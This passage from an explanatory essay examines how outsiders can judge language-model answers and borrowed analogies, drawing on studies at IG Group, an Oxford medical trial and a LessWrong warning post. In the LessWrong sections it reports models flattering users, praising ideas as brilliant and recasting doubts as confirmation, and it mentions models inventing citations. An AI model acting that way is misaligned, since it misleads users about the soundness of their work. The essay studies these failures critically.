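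In one of his demonstrations, he asked ChatGPT about the "too much choice" effect, the claim that people choose less readily or are less satisfied when they have more options. ChatGPT described the effect, the evidence for it and how to avoid it. It mentioned the controversy over whether the effect is real only after the follow-up question. An analysis of 50 experiments had found an average effect of almost zero, which someone borrowing the idea for use outside psychology would need to know.

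Another demonstration used a medical question about an invented organ, the Glianorex. Researchers had written such questions to test whether models would respond that they couldn't answer. ChatGPT picked an answer and supported it by analogy with real medicine. When asked whether it could be wrong, it replied that the disorder in the question seemed to be hypothetical. So a model can identify a problem with an analogy it has just used to support an answer.

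Hills repeated each demonstration more than ten times, with similar results, and found comparable behaviour in three other models. But he chose questions on which the first answer was already known to be flawed. In the exchanges he prints in most detail, ChatGPT's reply begins "Yes, I could be wrong". If it also says that after a good answer, the admission can't help readers tell good answers from bad ones, and may just make them doubt every answer more. To find out, someone would have to ask ChatGPT whether it could be wrong after both right and wrong answers, and measure how readers' judgements changed.

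The model's reasons are more useful than its admission. A pharmacologist who asks the question about the groundwater proposal might get a list that includes leaky capillaries, drug binding and changes in the tissue. They could recognise the first two and ask a hydrogeologist how the third would affect the calculation. The prompt could help readers find differences between the fields, and perhaps claims about the source that the model had simplified. It takes little effort, so it is worth using even though nobody has shown that it helps readers tell sound analogies from unsound ones. However, the number of objections isn't evidence of whether the analogy is sound.

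### How insiders check

Outsiders might judge better by copying what experts do. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*, Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026) watched ten scientists and engineers check a model's answers. Each wrote twelve questions about three of their own papers, then read the answers and said aloud what was wrong with them. The model, Mixtral 8x7B, was small and already old, so it made many mistakes.

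The experts compared the answers with the papers and looked closely at numbers, figures and equations. Some had written questions to test the system, and one had made some of them misleading to see whether it would accept a false suggestion. All ten noticed places where the system had misinterpreted a paper. An outsider would almost certainly miss many of these errors. One answer said that a diffractive optic works through reflection, refraction, absorption and diffusion. All of these can happen to light, but the expert saw immediately that the list left out diffraction, the principle the device depends on. An outsider could likewise fail to notice that an analogy omits a critical factor, because everything it does include belongs to the right subject.

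Only one of the ten experts set out to check the citations. A few others noticed errors by accident, including one who saw mistakes in their own name. The researchers then gave everyone a checklist based on errors that earlier experts had found. According to the paper's table, eight people using the checklist reported invented or incorrect citation details, although the text names five. The researchers suggest that the experts may not have known that models invent citations, or may have found checking them too tedious in the limited time.

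No comparison group read the answers twice without the checklist, so a second look may explain some of the improvement. The researchers also didn't measure how often experts objected to something that was correct, so the results can't show whether the checklist helped experts tell correct statements from incorrect ones. It probably did for citations, since an author's name or a page number is easy to confirm. The checklist had 34 questions, and the experts found it tiring.

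Insiders did well on checks that mostly depend on knowing the subject, but they neglected to follow citations, which requires almost no knowledge of it. A pharmacologist can follow a citation as easily as a hydrogeologist can, and may be more likely to because they have less reason to feel that they already know the answer. Following the citation in the groundwater proposal would expose the wrong manual, but these results suggest that a hydrogeologist might never do so.

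Outsiders can also copy the experts' habit of comparing the answer with the question. One expert asked how diffractive optics are made and got a description of what they do. "Most everything here is true, but none of it is how they're made," the expert said. Likewise, a user might ask whether groundwater software can handle capillaries and get an accurate account of how it handles aquifers. The user doesn't need to know hydrogeology to notice that the question wasn't answered, but does need the patience to reread it.

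Omissions are the hardest errors for an outsider to catch. One expert worried that readers who didn't know a paper couldn't tell when an answer had skipped an important part of it. A checklist can remind the pharmacologist to ask what the model left out, but only someone who knows the method can judge whether the reply is complete.

### Machine-checked proof

When the borrowed idea is mathematical, an outsider may be able to use a proof assistant instead of judging whether an argument is convincing. A proof assistant, such as Lean, is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from stated assumptions by fixed rules. A model can write the proof, and someone who can't follow it can still run the program. Fluent wording doesn't affect the result, though it can sway a person judging an explanation or a debate.

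Take Bartha's conjecture, by analogy with rectangles, that the cube is the largest box with a given total edge length. In symbols, if x, y and z are positive and x + y + z = c, then

xyz ≤ (c/3)³

If the program accepts a proof of this, the conclusion is true of boxes. The reader no longer has to judge the analogy with rectangles, because it was only a way of finding the conclusion.

The proof doesn't show that the user has asked the right question. A manufacturer who makes boxes without lids would waste cardboard by relying on the theorem about cubes, even though it is true, because the lidless box that uses the least cardboard for its volume is half as high as it is wide. So even a reader who never reads the proof has to understand the theorem's statement and check that the formal version matches the model's summary.

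For the groundwater proposal, a machine-checked proof could confirm part of the second check, on the relations in the two fields. It could show that leakage from a river and leakage from capillaries enter the equations in the same form, so a solution to one problem also solves the other once the symbols are swapped. Only measurements can show whether fluid in a real tumour obeys those equations.

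Writing the proof might also help with the differences between the fields, because a formal statement has to include every assumption the proof uses. To show that one can calculate the flow first and the drug concentrations afterwards, the proof would have to assume that the drug doesn't change how easily fluid moves through the tissue. Both the pharmacologist and the hydrogeologist were likely to miss this condition. With the assumption written out, the pharmacologist would only have to remember that the drug kills cells.

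## Outsiders using language models on specialist tasks

People who use a model at work also have to phrase the request, edit the output and answer for the result, which experiments with exam answers and short claims leave out. A few studies have followed outsiders through a whole task. None of the tasks involved an analogy, but in each one people had to accept, change or reject a model's output in a field they didn't know well.

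### Writing articles at a trading firm

*The GenAI Wall Effect* (Vendraminelli, DosSantos and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 78 employees of IG Group, a British online trading firm. Twelve were web analysts, who regularly wrote investing articles for the firm's website. Another 26 were marketing specialists, who knew roughly what the analysts did but had never written such articles. The other 40 were technologists, mostly software developers and data scientists, with no background in writing or marketing.

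Each participant planned an article, choosing its structure, keywords and main points, and then wrote it. The researchers gave some of them, chosen at random, a language-model tool built for IG. The table shows the average grades, on a scale from 1 to 5, from Harvard Business Review's *Gen AI Won't Make Your Employees Experts* (2026).

| Group | Plan, without the model | Plan, with the model | Article, with the model |
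|---|---|---|---|
| Web analysts | 3.82 | 4.12 | 3.96 |
| Marketing specialists | 3.04 | 4.18 | 3.92 |
| Technologists | 3.02 | 4.05 | 3.38 |

With the model, analysts, marketers and technologists planned about equally well, and better than analysts without it. The marketers' articles also matched the analysts' in quality, but the technologists' articles did not. Vendraminelli and colleagues use the term "GenAI wall" for the point beyond which the model does little to close the gap between outsiders and insiders.

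Harvard Business Review reports that technologists who wrote without the model averaged 3.42, so the model doesn't seem to have helped them. *Gen AI Boosts Productivity, But Can't Turn Novices Into Experts* (Rand, 2026) gives 3.42 as their score with the model. One of the two accounts may have swapped the figures, but the difference is too small to matter.

The groups were also small. If half of each group had the model, the comparison of articles involved six analysts, 13 marketers and 20 technologists. If individual grades had a standard deviation of 0.7 points, the margin of error on the difference between analysts and marketers would be about 0.7 points, so the marketers might really have been half a point worse than the analysts. The margin on the gap between marketers and technologists would be about half a point, nearly as large as the gap. Charter, a publication about work, also points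 out that the sample was very small and covered only one set of marketing tasks.

### Poor judgement or poor editing?

The technologists' low scores could mean that they couldn't tell good writing from bad, or that they could tell but couldn't produce it. In *Hitting the 'GenAI wall'*, Candelon and Bojinov (2026) favour the first explanation, based on interviews after the experiment. Technologists cut what they saw as marketing spin, made articles too short to do well in search engines, and deleted calls to action. One data scientist admitted not understanding the model's suggestions and said, "I added random stuff to make it more 'marketing.'" Another removed large parts of a draft because he preferred articles to be clear and direct. They seem to have confidently judged the drafts by the standards of technical documentation.

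Harvard Business Review reports a different problem, which is that many technologists copied the model's suggestions into their articles because they didn't know how to adapt them. Bojinov, one of the researchers, similarly told Charter that people working in an area they don't understand are "just performing at the baseline of the model". Some technologists may have pasted the model's text while others cut parts of it. A pasted article gets the grade the model's draft deserves, while bad editing lowers that grade.

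We would need a grade for the unedited drafts to know which mattered more. If they deserved 3.9, the technologists' changes lowered the grade by half a point. If they deserved 3.4, the technologists did no harm, and the marketers and analysts improved theirs. The marketers may also have started with better drafts. McFowland, another of the researchers, told Rand that the marketers were better at finding the information they needed from the model. A cleaner test of judgement would ask all three groups to pick the best draft from the same set, without editing any of them.

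The grades are also an imperfect check on the interviews. According to Rand, the researchers graded articles for clarity and writing competence, using a scoring chart from IG's head of research. An article that doesn't invite readers to open an account might sell less but still be clear and competent, so it's hard to say how much such cuts lowered the grades.

The good plans don't show that technologists can judge a plan either, because someone who submitted the model's plan unread would have done just as well if the plan was good. Candelon and Bojinov think technologists can judge one, because a plan follows a template and even novices can evaluate the model's suggestions. But the three groups' assisted plans scored within 0.13 points of each other, as one would expect if most people handed in something close to the model's version. Rand also reports that the model cut the average time for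 planning from about 63 minutes to 23, and for writing from 87 minutes to 22, which doesn't leave long for checking.

Candelon and Bojinov also argue that the experiment counts against the claim that a model's ideas fail when people carry them out. They think the bottleneck is the person's distance from the field, not the quality of the idea. But the researchers who carried out ideas for Si and colleagues worked in the relevant field, and the model's ideas still lost more of their appeal than the experts' ideas did. A user who borrows from an unfamiliar field risks both choosing a bad idea and knowing too little to carry out a good one.

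A pharmacologist with the groundwater proposal is like the marketers in some parts of the work and like the technologists in others. Olga Pirog, who ran data and AI transformation at IG, told Harvard Business Review that the marketers already knew what good content looked like and lacked only practice in writing it. A pharmacologist likewise knows what a believable drug concentration looks like and would reject an absurd one. But when setting up the program, they could, like the technologists, delete something important because they didn't recognise its purpose. For example, they might simplify the conditions at the edge of the modelled region, which can change the concentrations everywhere inside it without making any of them look absurd.

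People can also rely too much on a model for tasks they know how to do. BCG Henderson Institute's *Gen AI increases productivity and expands capabilities* (2024) describes an earlier BCG experiment on tasks within the participants' own abilities. Participants did much better with a model where it was highly capable, but tended to over-rely on it where it fell short of expert level.

The IG experiment dates from 2024, and a current model might write articles that need no editing. Technologists could then match the quality of the analysts' articles by pasting in the model's drafts, but they would still be unable to tell when a draft was bad.

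### Lay people with medical questions

A user can also make a model's answer less accurate by leaving something out of the question. Medicine is a good field for studying this because models do well on its exams. Heise's *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement* reports that models such as GPT-4o get near-perfect scores on tests of medical knowledge, and that health authorities are considering chatbots as a first point of contact for patients.

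In a randomised trial published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026, Bean, Payne and colleagues at Oxford tested whether the public can make use of language models' medical knowledge. They gave 1,298 people in the UK descriptions of medical situations and asked which conditions might be responsible and what to do, such as staying at home or calling an ambulance. Some participants used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while a control group used any source they liked. The researchers also gave the descriptions directly to the models.

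| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

People with a model did no better than the control group on either question. The 60-point drop in the first column is much larger than anything in the IG experiment, and it arose in at least two places.

Part of the problem arose in the conversations between participants and models. According to Nature Asia (2026), a site run by the journal's publisher, the researchers read 30 of the exchanges closely and found that participants often gave the model incomplete or incorrect information, and that the models sometimes gave misleading or incorrect information back. When the models worked alone, they were given the whole scenario, so they didn't depend on a lay person to choose what to mention.

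The rest arose when people wrote their answers. GPT-4o named at least one relevant condition in about two-thirds of its conversations, roughly twice as often as people gave one in their final answers. So people used a correct suggestion only about half the time at best. They may have disbelieved it, forgotten it, or preferred another condition on the same list. In the terms used for analogies, their recall was poor, because they failed to use good suggestions. This is a different problem from accepting too much, which is the usual concern about outsiders.

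The participants weren't ill. Someone with a real headache may describe it better and take more care over the answer than someone who has read about one. The models are from 2024, and newer ones may do more to draw out missing details, as doctors routinely do because patients don't know which symptoms matter.

Someone who asks a language model for an analogy may not know which details to include. A pharmacologist knows a lot about tumours, but not which facts about them are relevant to groundwater software. If the request describes only an implant, a drug and some healthy tissue, the model may return a mapping of those three things that is correct but incomplete. If the request also mentions leaky capillaries and dying cells, the model can account for them. A model may therefore perform better when tested on a full description of a research problem than it will for a user who writes two sentences.

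### Breakthroughs that probably aren't real

In the trial and at IG, researchers chose the tasks and graded the answers. People working on their own ideas with a model usually have nobody to do this. In September 2025, eggsyntax posted a warning for them on the forum LessWrong, titled *Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn't real*. It describes people who come to believe, after long conversations with a model, that they have made an important discovery.

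Several of the warning signs in the post are about borrowing between fields. The idea often combines elements from several fields in new ways, and the person hasn't published peer-reviewed research in the area. Ballantyne calls such a person an epistemic trespasser. Words such as "quantum", "fractal" and "emergent" are common. The model may praise the idea as brilliant, or treat the person's doubts as a sign that the idea is right.

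The post recommends three steps:

1. Give a written account of the idea to a leading model in a new account with no memory of earlier conversations. Ask for a critical analysis without saying whose idea it is, and decide beforehand how much weight to give the answer.
2. State a specific, quantitative hypothesis, design an experiment that could prove it false, publish the prediction in advance, and run the experiment.
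3. Write the shortest and clearest version possible, say which tests it has passed, and ask other people for comments.

The post advises people to use a new account because a model that has spent weeks developing an idea with someone may well defend it. For the same reason, the post warns them not to take a critical answer back to the first model, which may persuade them that the criticism is wrong.

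Readers of the post tried the first step and got mixed results. One submitted an essay that presents ageing as a side effect of the body's suppression of cancer. Gemini 2.5 Pro called it masterfully written and scientifically valid to a very large extent. GPT-5 rated its validity as moderate to high and its novelty as moderate. Claude Opus 4.1 gave it 7 out of 10 for validity but 2 out of 10 for novelty, and objected that naked mole rats resist cancer and also live a long time. The essay's author thought Claude came closest to the truth. Another reader remembered hearing a similar idea at conferences on ageing, which also suggests the low novelty score was fair.

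Another test used a text that borrowed between fields. A reader had asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet for something "visionary" at the intersection of several sources on artificial intelligence, autism and the brain, and then had models rewrite it many times. The reader called the result slop and hadn't read the final version. GPT-5 Pro ranked the text above several well-known essays, but when a prompt described the task as filtering out spam from cranks, the text was judged to be crank work. The text hadn't changed, so at least one of these verdicts reflected the wording of the request.

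These are single trials with models that are now a year old, but like the experiments on second opinions, they suggest that a model's reasons are more useful than its verdict. An outsider can look up a reason, such as naked mole rats' resistance to cancer, but has no way to check a score of 7 out of 10.

Even with a fairly good check, most approved breakthroughs would be false, because real ones are rare. Suppose one claimed breakthrough in 100 is real, and a new model approves 90% of the real ones and 20% of the rest. Then only about 4% of the approved ones would be real. This may be why the post calls the second step, an experiment, even more important than the first.

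### Objections to the checks

Charlie Steiner, another LessWrong user, argued that the second step sets a false standard for science. Scientists also make observations without a hypothesis, build instruments, and find simpler explanations for existing results. Somebody can do useful work and leave the experiment to others. Another reader cited Darwin, whose theory explained many known facts at once. On this view, a person with a good explanatory idea from another field might fail the test and wrongly give up.

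Steiner proposed asking whether a person with a new idea knows the state of the art in the field and has done the hard work of making the idea useful to scientists there. Someone with a new theory of particle physics, for example, should know the existing theory and the mathematics it requires. This test is demanding for an outsider, but it would be useful in the groundwater case because a pharmacologist who passed it would know that tumour modellers already have the mathematics.

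The post's author accepted much of this but kept the experiment step, because people who have been fooled would take any exception as permission to skip it. In many of the cases the author had seen, the ideas were too vague to yield any prediction, and some added quantities with different units. An outsider can check units without knowing much about either field, since a formula that adds a length to a time is wrong whatever analogy it came from.

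Another objection was that a correct and new result may still interest nobody, which one reader who reviews conference papers often sees. The three steps would not detect this, because they test whether an idea is true and new, not whether the target field has any use for it. The author thought importance was too subjective to include. This is less of a concern for users with a practical problem, since they already know why they want the answer.

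Another reader doubted that the intended audience exists. In this reader's experience, models help only with tasks that are very easy, that don't need precision, or that the user could have done alone. The reader also thought that anyone skilled enough to do new research would notice a made-up theory. The author considered this too strong and cited studies in which people rated models' ideas at least as highly as human ones in blind tests. But Si and colleagues later found that such ratings predict results poorly, so the studies do little to answer the objection. The borrowed methods that Shen and colleagues implemented are better evidence.

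### A user who recognised the description

One reader of the post in 2025 was working with a model on a project that combined several fields, and saw an "eerie overlap" with the list of warning signs. They felt crushed and humiliated. They had already wondered whether the model was leading them on, but hadn't known that this happened to enough people to need a warning.

They half-convinced themselves that the post didn't apply to them, because they believed the reasoning was their own and the model had only helped organise it. They kept working, in constant dread. None of the experts they wrote to replied, and they didn't want to publish the idea openly in case it was good. They eventually decided to prepare a paper for peer review, because reviewers would have to make an honest attempt to assess it.

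The account doesn't say whether the idea was right, so it isn't evidence for or against outsiders' judgement. It does show why general warnings may not help much in judging an idea. The list describes how people who are wrong typically behave, and someone with a sound idea from several fields could match most of it. The user needed an insider to assess the idea itself but couldn't find one, and guessed that experts were swamped with nonsense that resembled the user's work. If so, models make the problem worse by generating many more proposals for experts to review without increasing the number of experts.

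Their decision to seek peer review was reasonable, but a reviewer may spend hours on a paper that took a model minutes to write. Someone who can run even a small test before submitting gives the reviewer a better reason to read the paper.

### Successes, and why nobody can give a rate

Outsiders have succeeded at specialist tasks with language models. At IG, marketers who had never done the analysts' job wrote articles that graders rated about as highly as the analysts' articles. Technologists who used the model planned better than analysts who didn't. In the study by Shen and colleagues, methods from economics and chess improved predictions in biology, but the researchers knew biology and could measure the errors directly.

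Both successes involved a capable model and someone who could recognise a good result without knowing everything about how the model had produced it. The firm had a scoring chart for articles, and the biologists had measurements to predict. This fits Goldman's point that outsiders can judge success once they can see it. The pattern is also partly a selection effect, because successes that nobody can recognise are never recorded.

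Individual reports are even more selective. LessWrong keeps a public page of posts it has rejected, some because the writer seemed to have fallen for a model's flattery. No such page lists engineers who borrowed a method from another field and found that it worked. Meanwhile, a company that sells a model has good reason to publicise discoveries made with it and little reason to publicise failures. Nobody collects reports of successes and failures in the same way, so comparing their numbers means very little.

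Suppose a forum rejects 100 false breakthroughs in a month from people who used a model to combine fields. Its moderators would see the same 100 posts whether 120 people had tried this and only 20 were right, or 10,000 had tried it and the other 9,900 had either found something modest and useful or dropped a bad idea after checking it.

The post's claim that many more people have been fooled than have made real breakthroughs is very probably true, but it is weak evidence about ordinary transfers, because breakthroughs are rare for experts too. A pharmacologist who tries a groundwater program on stored data isn't claiming a breakthrough, and their chance of success could be much higher. To estimate that chance, someone would have to recruit users before they ask for an analogy, record every proposal they receive and whether they accept it, and test a random sample of both the accepted and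 the rejected proposals. The sample should include rejected proposals because people also reject good ideas, which was a large part of the loss in the medical trial.
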